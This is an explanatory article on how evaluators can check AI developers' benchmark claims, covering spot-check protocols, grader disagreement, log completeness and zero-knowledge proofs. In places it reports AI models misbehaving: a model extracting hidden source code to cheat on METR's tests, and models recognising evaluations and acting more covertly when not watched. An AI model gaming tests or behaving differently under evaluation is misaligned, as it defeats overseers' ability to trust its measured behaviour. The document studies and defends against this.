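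A result on generated tasks holds only for the kind of tasks the program generates. If independent evidence showed that the generated and real tasks differ by at most 3 points in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), then a rate of 70% on the generated tasks would mean a rate between 67% and 73% on the real ones. The protocol doesn't provide this evidence, and Couteau and colleagues point out that getting it is a separate statistical problem, which may itself take a large sample.

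The difference affects small groups of tasks most. If a group makes up 10% of the generated tasks and the two populations differ by 2 points, the group's success rate can be off by as much as 50 points under their formula. Generators also tend to represent rare cases badly. A high score on generated tasks in an uncommon programming language is therefore weak evidence of how well the developer's model handles real ones.

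### One audit set for many evaluators

If ten evaluators each check the claim alone, they make 29,520 runs in total. With generated tasks, the developer can instead run one public set once, and each evaluator can recheck its own random sample of the results.

Nobody with an interest in the outcome should choose that set. Couteau and colleagues suggest that the parties first fix the model, the generator, the grading rules and the exact formula for turning a public number into seeds. The parties then wait for a number that none of them can predict or influence, such as the result of a named lottery. A random beacon would also work, such as the League of Entropy, a network that regularly publishes random values. The lottery is attractive because anyone able to rig it would have a more profitable use for that ability than passing an audit.

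Once the lottery number is public, anyone can reconstruct the same 11,805 tasks. Ten evaluators with 119 rechecks each make 1,190 runs, while the developer makes its 11,805 runs only once. Each evaluator still has to draw its rechecks privately after the developer has sent its results, rather than derive them from the lottery number.

The same runs can support several claims, such as one about correct answers and another about harmful ones. For k grading rules, the formula for the number of tasks becomes 8 ln(2k/δ)/g², provided the parties fix the rules before the draw. It gives 19,173 tasks for ten rules and 26,541 for a hundred, which is little more than twice the number for one rule. But the developer has to grade the outputs separately under each rule, which may well cost more than the runs if people do the grading.

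The ten evaluators use the same set, so any error in it affects all of their audits. There is up to a 5% chance that the 11,805 tasks are unrepresentative by more than 1.25 points, and if they are, all ten evaluators may reach the same wrong verdict. Ten agreeing audits of one public set are therefore weaker evidence than ten agreeing audits with separate samples. The parties can reduce this risk by making the set larger, but not by inviting more evaluators.

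With real tasks, sharing is possible only if everyone trusts a single party to collect and publish the set. Couteau and colleagues consider this a much less reasonable assumption than trust in a lottery.

### Claims other than accuracy

The protocols check only claims about the share of cases in which some yes-or-no rule holds, but many other claims can be put in this form. For example, accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and a harm rate is the share that a grader marks as harmful.

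To check an average rating, the evaluator first turns each score into a pass or a fail. Suppose graders score helpfulness from 0 to 5. For each answer, the evaluator draws a random whole number from 1 to 5 and counts a pass if the score is at least that number. An answer with a score of 4 passes four times in five, so the overall pass rate equals the average score divided by 5.

Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check it at 80% confidence, the evaluator needs two rates over all answers: how often the model states 80%, and how often it states 80% and is right. The second divided by the first should be 0.8. Comparing the approval rates of two groups needs four rates, two for each group. A stricter fairness criterion, equalized odds, compares the groups separately among people with a positive true outcome and people with a negative one, so it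 needs eight.

Estimating a rate within a small group requires much more precision in the measurement over all cases. If the group makes up 10% of all cases, an error of half a percentage point in the overall rate can become an error of 5 points within the group. To compensate, the evaluator needs roughly ten times as many rechecks, and the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many runs. A generator that can produce cases directly from the group avoids this problem.

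The protocols can also check how robust a model is to typical rewordings of a question, though they give no assurance about the worst rewording. The generator produces pairs of questions that differ only in wording, and the evaluator checks how often the model's answers differ.

### Related protocols

The idea of having an untrusted party do most of the runs is older than Couteau and colleagues' paper. In 2013, Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson published a protocol for checking how many ones are in a long string of zeros and ones, which is the same problem as counting passes in a long list of results. The checker reads only a small part of the string, but the honest prover has to read all of it. Reading the whole list would be impractical for a developer if it contained every task a generator can produce.

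Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum (2025) removed this requirement. According to Couteau and colleagues, the checker in that protocol needs queries in proportion to 1/g, but the number the prover needs grows with 1/g³ and, more slowly, with the length of the list. The prover has to estimate many partial counts again each time the check repeats. Couteau and colleagues draw one sample at the start and do everything else on that sample, so the prover's work grows with 1/g² and doesn't depend on the list's length. For a 5-point gap, 1/g³ is 20 times as large as 1/g².

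#### PAC verification

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification in 2021 to check a different claim, that a model is nearly as good as the best model of a given type. PAC means "probably approximately correct", a standard notion in learning theory. A developer might say that its model makes errors 30% of the time and that no model of the same type gets below 29%. A spot check can confirm the 30%, but it can't show how well models that the developer did not present would do.

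An evaluator can catch false replies by hiding examples whose answers it already knows among the questions it sends to the developer. According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), for a permitted error of η, the developer answers about 1/η² questions and the evaluator needs about 1/η examples with known answers. These numbers grow at the same rates as in Couteau and colleagues' spot check, so the spot check's division of labour is not new. Couteau and colleagues add separate accounting for tasks and runs, the choice between real and generated tasks, and an allowance for graders who disagree.

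#### Two rivals and one check

Canetti and colleagues reduce the evaluator's work further, to a single query, by adding a second prover with the opposite interest. Their evaluator must decide which of two models is more accurate. It draws a sample of questions and asks both provers for the models' answers and the correct ones. If the provers disagree anywhere, the evaluator checks one point of disagreement. Whichever prover was wrong there has lied, so the evaluator uses the other prover's answers for everything else.

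The same idea could apply to the 70% claim, with a competitor as the second prover. The developer and the competitor would each report results for the evaluator's 2,952 tasks, and the evaluator would run one task where their results differed. The competitor would need access to the model, which it might get through a commercial product.

For very precise comparisons, Canetti and colleagues use a splitting method like the one above. One prover states a total and then the totals of the two halves, and its rival points to the half that contains a lie. They repeat this until one item is left, and the evaluator checks it. A rival who knows the true results can lead the evaluator to the lie in a single descent. In the version with one developer, the evaluator has to choose halves at random and start again 119 times, because nobody can tell it where the lie is.

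The saving depends on at least one prover being honest. If both report the same false result, the evaluator has no disagreement to check. Two AI companies with similar products might both prefer that nobody look closely at a popular benchmark. Canetti and colleagues argue that provers with opposing interests often have a reason to tell the truth even if neither is honest by nature. They mention that competing parties already use a related protocol commercially to check ordinary computations, whereas their own results for comparing models are theorems. In the most precise version, the provers may also need computation that grows exponentially with input length, and Canetti and colleagues show that no general protocol can avoid this.

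#### Claims about training data

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) applies spot checks to a measurement that takes even more computation than a long agent test. Data attribution estimates how much each training example influenced a model's behaviour. A company might use the estimates to decide how much to pay the people who supplied the data. The most direct method is to retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data and see what changes. The paper cites a study in which researchers trained three million small image classifiers for this purpose.

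Retraining a few hundred models and checking how well the company's scores predict the outcomes would not let an evaluator catch a simple fraud. A company that halves every score also halves what it pays, and its scores will still have some predictive power. If their average squared error is 0.22, the evaluator can't tell whether that is the best anyone could do or whether honest scores would have reached 0.022, so it also needs to know the smallest achievable error. A known method estimates this without computing the best scores, but the number of retrainings it needs is proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted excess over the smallest error.

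Karchmer and colleagues pass that work to the company. The evaluator sends a list of random subsets of the data, with a random seed for each training run, and the company returns all the trained models. The evaluator secretly selects a number of these models proportional to 1/ε², retrains them, and compares the results with what the company returned. It also trains a similar number of new models to measure the error of the company's scores. It uses the company's models to estimate the smallest achievable error, and rejects the scores if their error is clearly larger.

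The proof has to account for false models that the evaluator misses. Karchmer and colleagues show that the estimate hardly changes if the number of false models is at most proportional to 1/ε. A company that wants to change it more has to falsify a share of the list of at least order ε², and about 1/ε² rechecks are enough to find one of the false models. Ignoring constant factors, a permitted excess of 0.05 means 400 retrainings instead of 8,000, regardless of the amount of training data.

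An honest company passes only if training is repeatable, meaning that the same data and seed produce an equivalent model. Large training runs on many processors often aren't repeatable, so Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or final losses within a tolerance when the weights don't match exactly. They report no test of how well this works.

None of the three papers reports a trial with a real developer, and Couteau and colleagues say they are not proposing a complete auditing system. An evaluator could still try the simple spot check on the claim of 70% with existing technology. It needs only a list of tasks, a file of results and access to the model for 119 runs.

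## When developer and evaluator grade the same output differently

In the simple spot check, the evaluator rejects the claim if any of its 119 rechecks differs from the developer's report. This is fair only if a task gives the same result every time, whoever runs and grades it. AI agents' results can vary between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that build websites, compared two sets of first attempts at the same 980 tasks, with the same model and identical settings. On 113 tasks, or 11.5%, one attempt passed and the other failed. With a second model, the figure was 12.7%. If 11.5% of results changed between runs, an honest developer would have about a one in two million chance of passing all 119 rechecks. Even if only 1% changed, an honest developer would fail 70% of the time.

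Both models ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, also found that it doesn't. They tested coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and scores from identical tests varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Servers round numbers and group requests slightly differently each time, and a small difference early in a run can lead the agent to a different solution.

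This variation also lets a developer raise its reported success rate by retrying failed tasks. One agent in the study solved 63.5% of tasks in a single attempt, on average, and 76.2% at least once in five attempts. A developer that kept the best of five attempts would overstate the agent's success rate by nearly 13 percentage points and still have a genuine transcript for every pass.

The evaluator can avoid variation between runs by regrading the developer's stored outputs, but it then has to trust that the model produced them and did so on its first attempt. The developer and evaluator may still grade the same output differently.

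### How much disagreement a check can tolerate

Couteau and colleagues describe this disagreement with two numbers. The graders may disagree completely on a share ρ of cases, and on all other cases their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, may differ by at most γ. If the only grades are pass and fail, γ is 0 and ρ is simply the share of outputs on which the graders disagree. The average difference between the graders, which Couteau and colleagues call the mean mismatch, is then at most

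κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

The protocol checks the success rate according to the developer's grader, but the evaluator sees only its own grades. These can make a true claim look worse by κ and a false claim look better by κ, so the usable gap is

η = g − 2κ

Suppose the two graders disagree on 3% of outputs and the developer claims a 70% pass rate. If the claim is true by the developer's grading, the evaluator's grader may pass only 67%. If the developer's grader really passes just under 65%, the claim is false, but the evaluator's grader may pass almost 68%. An evaluator that measures 67.5% therefore can't tell whether the claim is true. The formula gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the disagreement can erase the whole 5-point gap. With a 10-point gap, a true claim gives the evaluator at least 67% and a false one at most 63%, which leaves 4 points between them.

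More runs don't solve the problem. Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol works for pass-or-fail grades when the gap is smaller than twice the graders' disagreement rate, ρ, however much work the two sides do. For a 5-point gap, the graders must therefore agree on more than 97.5% of outputs.

An evaluator that reran the tasks and treated *WatchPoint*'s 11.5% as disagreement would need a gap of more than 23 points. This is too pessimistic if passes turn into failures about as often as failures turn into passes, because the average then hardly changes. The evaluator could instead compare the number of passes in the original run and the rerun, so that opposite changes cancel. By a rough calculation, it would still need many hundreds of rechecks for a 5-point gap, and the developer's help would save few of them.

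### Following a false total down to one result

When honest graders can disagree, the evaluator has to count mismatches instead of rejecting at the first one. Couteau and colleagues do this with the splitting method, in which the developer states a total and divides it between two halves of the list. The evaluator then picks one half at random, and the developer repeats the process for that half.

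Suppose the evaluator's grader would pass five of eight tasks (1, 2, 4, 5 and 7), but the developer claims seven passes. It might divide its false total like this:

| Tasks | Passes by the evaluator's grader | Passes claimed | Excess per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 5 | 7 | 0.25 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5–8 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5–6 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 7–8 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

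The developer has added two passes to eight tasks, an excess of 0.25 per task. Both are in the second half, so the excess per task is 0 in the first half and 0.5 in the second, which still averages 0.25. The average stays the same at every split because the two new claims must add up to the old one, so it is also 0.25 over all the single tasks where the evaluator might end up. The excess on a single task can't be more than 1, so at least a quarter of the descents must end at a false result. Here the false results are tasks 6 and 8, two of the eight.

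The developer can put the false passes elsewhere, but the average doesn't change. If the developer understates one part of the list, it has to overstate another part by more, which only adds false results. It also can't adapt its answer, because it has to state both halves before it learns which one the evaluator will follow.

Now suppose the developer is honest and reports six passes because its grader accepts task 6 and the evaluator's doesn't. One descent in eight will end in a mismatch, which is the share of tasks on which the graders disagree. Apart from sampling error, then, at most a share κ of descents end in a mismatch if the developer is honest, and at least g − κ do if the claim is false. With a 10-point gap (g) and 3% disagreement (κ), these bounds are 3% and 7%, and the evaluator accepts the claim if at most 5% of descents end in a mismatch.

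If the scores are on a scale, the evaluator turns both scores into a pass or a fail using the same random threshold. The probability of a mismatch then equals the difference between the scores as a fraction of the maximum score. For example, scores of 3 and 4 out of 5 give a mismatch one time in five.

### How disagreement raises the number of queries

In Couteau and colleagues' formulas, the evaluator makes 24g × ln(12/δ)/η² queries and the developer makes 32 × ln(12/δ)/η² runs, where δ is the permitted probability of each kind of error. For a 10-point gap, 3% disagreement and a δ of 5%, the evaluator makes 8,221 queries and the developer makes 109,613 runs.

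An evaluator working alone with its own grader would need only 4,612 runs by Hoeffding's bound. By the formulas, the protocol saves queries at this error rate only when the gap is below about 5.6 points. But the constants in the formulas come from a simple proof and are far from tight. The normal approximation gives about 770 queries for the same protocol and about 1,500 for the evaluator alone, so the developer's help would roughly halve the number of queries the evaluator needs. For pass-or-fail grades, Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol can improve on g/η² by more than a constant factor.

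They also describe a variant for scores on a scale, which ignores differences of up to γ. Small honest differences then no longer count as mismatches, and the number of queries grows with (ρ + η)/η². In their example, the graders never differ by more than 0.1, and a gap of 21 points leaves a usable gap of 1 point. The leading factor falls from 2,100 to 100. With the constants included and a δ of 5%, the number of queries falls about eightfold, from 276,000 to 35,000. An evaluator working alone would need 73,778. The developer has to grade about 1.75 million outputs in either version. The variant doesn't help with pass-or-fail grades, which have no small differences to ignore.

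### How often graders disagree

Few published comparisons of graders show agreement close to what a 5-point gap requires. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI judge and human raters disagreed on 11.7% of a model's answers to legal questions. In 10.8% of all cases, the judge failed an answer that the humans had passed, for example because it was accurate but not specific enough. In the other 0.9%, the judge passed an answer that the humans had failed. The model therefore scored 72.0% with the human raters and 62.1% with the judge.

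Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa (unrelated to κ above), which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports values of 0.84 to 0.92 between a person and an AI judge that had notes on what each task required, and describes this as almost perfect. But if both graders pass 70% of outputs, they disagree on 3% to 7% of them at these values, which is still too much. The study also counted ambiguous cases as agreement, so the real disagreement rate may be higher.

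Agreement depends on what the graders judge. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), kappa between people and AI judges was 0.86 for the accuracy of an agent's final output but only 0.48 for the soundness of its plan to validate its explanation. The human graders also agreed less with each other about the plans.

Graders can disagree widely about single answers and still agree on the average. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, the highest and lowest marks that human reviewers gave the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 raw points. Yet the AI judge's average mark was within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average. Either grader might be good enough for a claim about the average mark, but an auditor who compared individual marks would find many large differences.

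Grading code with automated tests avoids most of this disagreement, but the tests may not measure what people care about. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four software project maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. After an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness, the automated grader's pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate, partly because they judged style as well as function. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted.

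The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, for example because the tests reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. Reviewers also disagreed about how many tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 among 731, and human engineers found 249.

### Estimating disagreement with a pilot

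The protocol from Couteau and colleagues assumes a limit on disagreement, which they call a promise, but does not check that it holds. A developer benefits from a generous limit because false results can then pass as honest disagreement. For example, the lenient grader that passes one failure in seven disagrees with a correct grader on 5% of all outputs. An evaluator that allowed for 5% disagreement would have no reason to object to the resulting score of 70%.

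The evaluator can estimate the disagreement before the audit by running a pilot in which both sides grade the same few hundred outputs without seeing each other's grades. If they agree on all of 300 randomly drawn outputs, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% overall, which leaves 3 points of a 5-point gap. With three disagreements, the upper limit rises to about 2.6%, which leaves none of the gap. The pilot takes more grading than the 119 rechecks of the simple spot check, and it may show that the audit can't work with these graders.

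For scores on a scale, the evaluator can estimate the average difference directly, since the proof for the main protocol requires only a limit on that average. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared an AI judge with the combined verdict of human experts on 135 examples, using a five-level scale. The two matched exactly on 66.7% of examples and were at most one level apart on 98.5%. If adjacent levels are a quarter of the scale apart, ρ is 1.5% and γ is 0.25, so the formula gives a κ of about 26 points, while the actual average difference was at most 9.4 points.

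A pilot can also help correct the score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses outputs that both a human and an AI judge have graded to estimate the judge's sensitivity, q₁ (the share of correct outputs it passes), and its specificity, q₀ (the share of incorrect outputs it fails). If the judge passes a share p of all outputs, the corrected success rate is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

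The lenient grader passes every correct output and fails six out of seven incorrect ones, so q₁ is 1 and q₀ is 6/7. The formula corrects this grader's 70% pass rate to 65%.

The pilot has to use outputs from the model under audit because a judge's error rates can differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured the denominator of this formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When one AI judge graded answers to biology questions, the denominator was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. The smaller the denominator, the more the formula magnifies any error in the estimates. In one comparison of two models, applying one model's error rates to the other reversed the result, with apparently high confidence. The judge's accuracy can also vary between kinds of output from the same model.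 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a success rate that allows for this variation.

### Fixing the scoring rule before the audit

A disputed scoring rule can matter more than sampling error. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

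| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of at least 24, whereas the upper end of the interval under the usual rule is only eight times its lower end. More runs would narrow the intervals but would not help decide which rule to use. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, so the grades on a few tasks can have a large effect.

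Couteau and colleagues require the parties to fix the grading procedure before anyone selects the audit tasks, because a developer that could choose the procedure after seeing the results could pick the one that produced the most flattering score. For an AI agent, the procedure should define cheating and state how it affects the grade. It should also cover refusals, crashed tools and runs that reach a time limit. If the grader is an AI model, the parties should fix its version and instructions too. They can publish a hash of the whole procedure so that nobody can change it later without being detected.

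The model may still cheat in a way that nobody foresaw. The developer and evaluator can agree in advance on a third person to decide such cases without knowing how each decision affects the claim. If many cases remain in dispute, the evaluator can report the result under each grading rule, as METR did.

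## What random checks assume, and how proofs and secure hardware can enforce it

An evaluator can fix the grading rules in advance, make 119 rechecks without finding a mismatch, and still accept a false claim. Rechecks detect reported results that differ from what a rerun would show. They support the claim of 70% only if the evaluator is testing the right model, nobody changed the model after the draw, the results include every attempt, the model performed as it normally would, and the tasks represent the capability in the claim. If one of these assumptions fails, more rechecks don't help, and the evaluator has to ask for a different kind of evidence.

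### Testing the model that the claim describes

If the test interface serves a different model from the one the claim describes, the evaluator gets an accurate success rate for the wrong model. To rule this out, the evaluator can ask the developer to commit to the model's weights and then show that both the tested model and the commercial product match the commitment. A hash alone doesn't reveal which weights a server is running, so somebody has to check those weights against it.

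Matching the weights is not enough to confirm that a deployed agent is the documented one. According to Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this check requires run records that identify the model, the version of its tool definitions and the version of each control, such as an approval step, and all of these must match what is in use. Zhao notes that a July 2026 NIST draft on AI documentation covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to future work. An evaluator should therefore ask for one commitment that covers the weights, scaffold and settings together.

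### Freezing the model before the draw

Couteau and colleagues assume that the parties collect the audit tasks after training and that nobody modifies the model during the audit. Their framework does not cover a developer that can change its model after learning the tasks. Such a developer could make the model pass every task on the evaluator's list while its success rate on the whole population of tasks stays at 65%.

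The remedy is for the developer to make a dated commitment to the model before the evaluator reveals any tasks or, for a shared public set, before the random beacon produces its value. Each public set then works for only one generation of models, because the developer can train the next model on it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) finds that a certificate based on known or reused test data may not hold on fresh data, and recommends test data independent of both the model and its training data.

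### A record of every run

Opening random records can't reveal runs that the developer left out, such as the 77 failures whose omission turned 65% into 70%. Financial auditors test completeness separately from occurrence, which means that the recorded events happened.

A developer can also leave out whole measurements. Suppose it tests a model with a true success rate of 65% on 20 separate samples of 1,000 tasks and publishes the best result. That result will average about 67.8% by chance alone. If the 20 tests also use different scaffolds, the difference from 65% can be larger. Trying many scaffolds is legitimate elicitation, but the developer then has to measure the best one on new tasks.

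Zhao proves that no analysis of the developer's own log can determine whether runs were left out. A developer that made 1,000 runs and recorded them all could have the same log as one that made 1,077 and left out 77 failures, and any procedure that reads only the log must give both the same verdict. Signatures and hash chains (logs in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one) don't change this, because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 deliberately omitted or invented log entries. A hash chain over the agent software's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

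The remedy is a second record that the audited party does not write. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, and the company's mail gateway lists four. Either something is missing from the log or somebody else used the account, though the gateway's list doesn't show who sent the fourth email.

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A developer's claim that "our model solves 70% of programming tasks" specifies none of these. To make it auditable, the developer might state that version 3 of the model, with a named scaffold, passed 700 of the 1,000 tasks on a committed list, with one attempt per task, between 1 and 14 March. The records would be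 the developer's table of results and the usage log of the cloud company that ran the model.

The verdict can then be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". If the cloud company's log shows 1,077 test runs in that period, the claim of one attempt per task is contradicted. If it shows 1,000, the claim is supported only if the developer could not have run the model anywhere else. A claim of completeness is therefore much easier to contradict than to support. If the log is lost, the claim is undecidable, and Zhao's auditor would name the missing record instead of accusing the developer.

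A large developer with its own data centres may have no outside company to keep the second record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a form of accounting in which a data centre registers what its chips do, and inspectors check that too little chip time is left unexplained for a large training run. A test of 1,000 tasks normally takes far less computation than a large training run, so it could easily fit within the unexplained time.

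An evaluator that makes its own fresh runs avoids the problem because it knows how many it made. Completeness matters most when the evaluator relies on stored records to save queries.

### Elicitation and behaviour under test

More runs can't make up for weak elicitation, because they only give a more precise estimate of the same weak result. So when a developer benefits from a low score, the evaluator has to ask for fine-tuning access or time to build its own scaffold.

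The model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt et al., 2026) collects recent evidence of this. Anthropic's research on internal representations found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified and 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned that it might be in a test in roughly 9% of transcripts. Reading transcripts may therefore reveal only some of the recognition, although these figures come from different tests.

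Recognising a test can change a model's behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily. OpenAI and Apollo Research observed more covert behaviour when they suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less when they introduced such reasoning.

Random rechecks don't detect this effect. The developer's 11,805 runs and the evaluator's 119 rechecks all look like tests, so the model may behave the same way in both and produce matching results. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour under test-like conditions minus its rate under conditions that resemble normal use. They prove that an average over both settings cannot reveal the difference. For example, a model that passes every task in one setting and none in the other averages 50%, as does a model that passes half in each.

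If a model behaves differently when tested, a claim that it solved a task under stated conditions is still true. A claim about how often customers will see it succeed becomes weaker, and a claim that a harmful behaviour is rare may be false. In a hypothetical case from the paper, a model behaves covertly in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims a rate below 10% in normal use. If testing lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in normal use is 25%.

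The evaluator can measure the difference by running the same tasks in both settings. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating it to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes 1,476 runs in each setting, or 2,952 in total, the same number as checking the claim of 70% without help. The grader must apply the same standard in both settings, or a difference in grading will look like a difference in behaviour.

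This is the central measurement in TRACE, an audit procedure from Vishwarupe and colleagues that produces a narrower claim instead of a score. Outsiders can make it without seeing the model's internals, but they need a convincing imitation of normal use. The difference has no clear meaning for tasks that exist only as tests, such as those in a competitive benchmark.

### Tasks that represent the capability

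A random check on a list of tasks provides no evidence about other kinds of task. Even if the questions are secret, a developer that knows which kinds of task will appear can concentrate its training on them. The model's score on those tasks is then genuine, but it is a poor guide to the broader capability.

*Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, treats this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. Each knows only some of the kinds of task that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer does best by training for that list. The paper proves that publishing an incomplete list cannot guarantee the most useful model.

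The proposed alternative is to keep the list private and draw one kind of task at random after the developer has chosen its model. The developer's best response is to train for everything the evaluator might test, in proportion to how likely it considers each kind. If those beliefs match the real importance of the tasks, the developer has nothing to gain from specialising. If they don't, the loss in average performance is at most

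4 × B × d

where B is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to any task's score, and d is the total variation distance between the developer's beliefs and the tasks' real importance. With scores from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.05 still allows a loss of up to 20 percentage points, so the guarantee is strong only if the beliefs are quite accurate.

Each round of testing reveals part of the private list. If there are N kinds of task and the evaluator reveals k of them in each of t rounds, the bound on the loss grows in proportion to kt/(kt + N). With 400 kinds, revealing one kind per round for ten rounds brings the bound to 2% of its maximum, and revealing 32 per round brings it to 44%. The evaluator can counteract this by adding kinds of task it had overlooked, for example after users report failures that no test predicted.

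Truong and colleagues simulated this with results from 48 models on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. Their 400 tasks drew on eight underlying skills, and the evaluator at first knew only tasks that used four of them. Without corrections, the loss from specialised training kept growing. When the evaluator corrected 10% or 20% of its distribution in every round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst results came from revealing many tasks and rarely updating them, which Truong and colleagues describe as the default for many benchmarks.

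A private test that gives the developer the right incentives may be too small to verify a score. The paper suggests revealing this many kinds of task per round:

k = σρN / (√(ρN) − σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores between kinds of task, and ρ is the share of the distribution that the evaluator corrects in each round. With 400 kinds, a ρ of 10% and a σ of 30 points, k is 2. Even if the evaluator asks thousands of questions of those two kinds, its estimate of the average over all kinds will have a standard error of about 21 points, which is far too large to distinguish 70% from 65%. The formula is a rough guide because it gives variance and misdirected training equal weight. An evaluator concerned with both probably needs separate tests. Private tests are harder for anyone else to audit, and evaluators can't easily measure what a developer believes.

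Even a well-chosen set of tasks can give a misleading average. Zhao describes a test of tools that flag AI agents with more permissions than they need. Misses and false alarms both lower a tool's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. One set of rules scored 0.654 overall, but its scores on six data sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every agent scored 0.601. An evaluator should therefore ask for separate results by source and for the score of a trivial method, such as flagging everything.

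### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test score

With zero-knowledge proofs like those in PrivaDE, a developer can show that a committed model achieved a certain score without handing over the model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, present a protocol that does this for language models:

1. The evaluator chooses what to measure and which values it will accept. The developer turns the model's architecture and the measurement into a fixed set of equations.
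2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. The evaluator chooses the test texts and sends them.
4. The developer runs the model, states the result, and commits to the output of every layer.
5. The developer proves, from the last layer back to the first, that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The evaluator checks that the steps fit together and that the result lies in the accepted range.

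In step 5, the proof reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers in a layer to claims about a few values at random points, so the developer doesn't send the large tables that make up each layer. A false table would almost certainly give the wrong values at those points. This protocol covers every layer, whereas PrivaDE checks a random sample of layers and has a substantial chance of missing an error. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues calculate that a false result passes with a probability of about 2^(−127), or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. This assumes that nobody can solve the mathematical problem the commitments rely on.

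That error rate covers only the computation on the chosen texts. The evaluator still has to allow for sampling error when generalising to other tasks. Even with a flawless proof of the results on 100 random tasks, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of error of nearly 14 points on the success rate over the full population of tasks.

Liang and colleagues estimated these costs for texts of 512 tokens on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip:

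| Model | One-time commitment | Proof | Check by the evaluator | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 175 s | 58.8 s | 0.43 s | 17.0 MiB |
| Llama-1.1B | 138 s | 53.2 s | 0.42 s | 17.3 MiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 206 s | 42.4 s | 0.42 s | 19.9 MiB |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 171 s | 41.0 s | 0.41 s | 16.9 MiB |

For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof took 131 seconds. That time doesn't depend on how long the developer trained the model, because the proof covers only the test. Proving the training itself takes far longer. An earlier system, Kaizen, needed 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

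These figures are sums of separately measured operations on artificial inputs, with some values interpolated, so they are not timings of a complete audit. The proof applies to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, which may behave slightly differently from the original.

For short questions, an evaluator could combine such proofs with the simple spot check. The developer would commit to the weights, report all 11,805 results, and prove only the 119 that the evaluator picks. The evaluator would need no access to the model. At 131 seconds each, the 119 proofs would take about 4.3 hours on one chip, and 2,952 proofs would take about 4.5 days.

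Agent runs are much harder to prove because their transcripts are long. Softmax, a step in the attention mechanism that relates each token to the others, took 56% to 64% of the proving time for the models in the table, and its proving time grows with the square of the text's length. If that pattern continued, proving this step alone would take well over a week on one chip for a single transcript of 100,000 tokens and a model with about a billion parameters. The largest current models also have far more parameters than the ones measured here.

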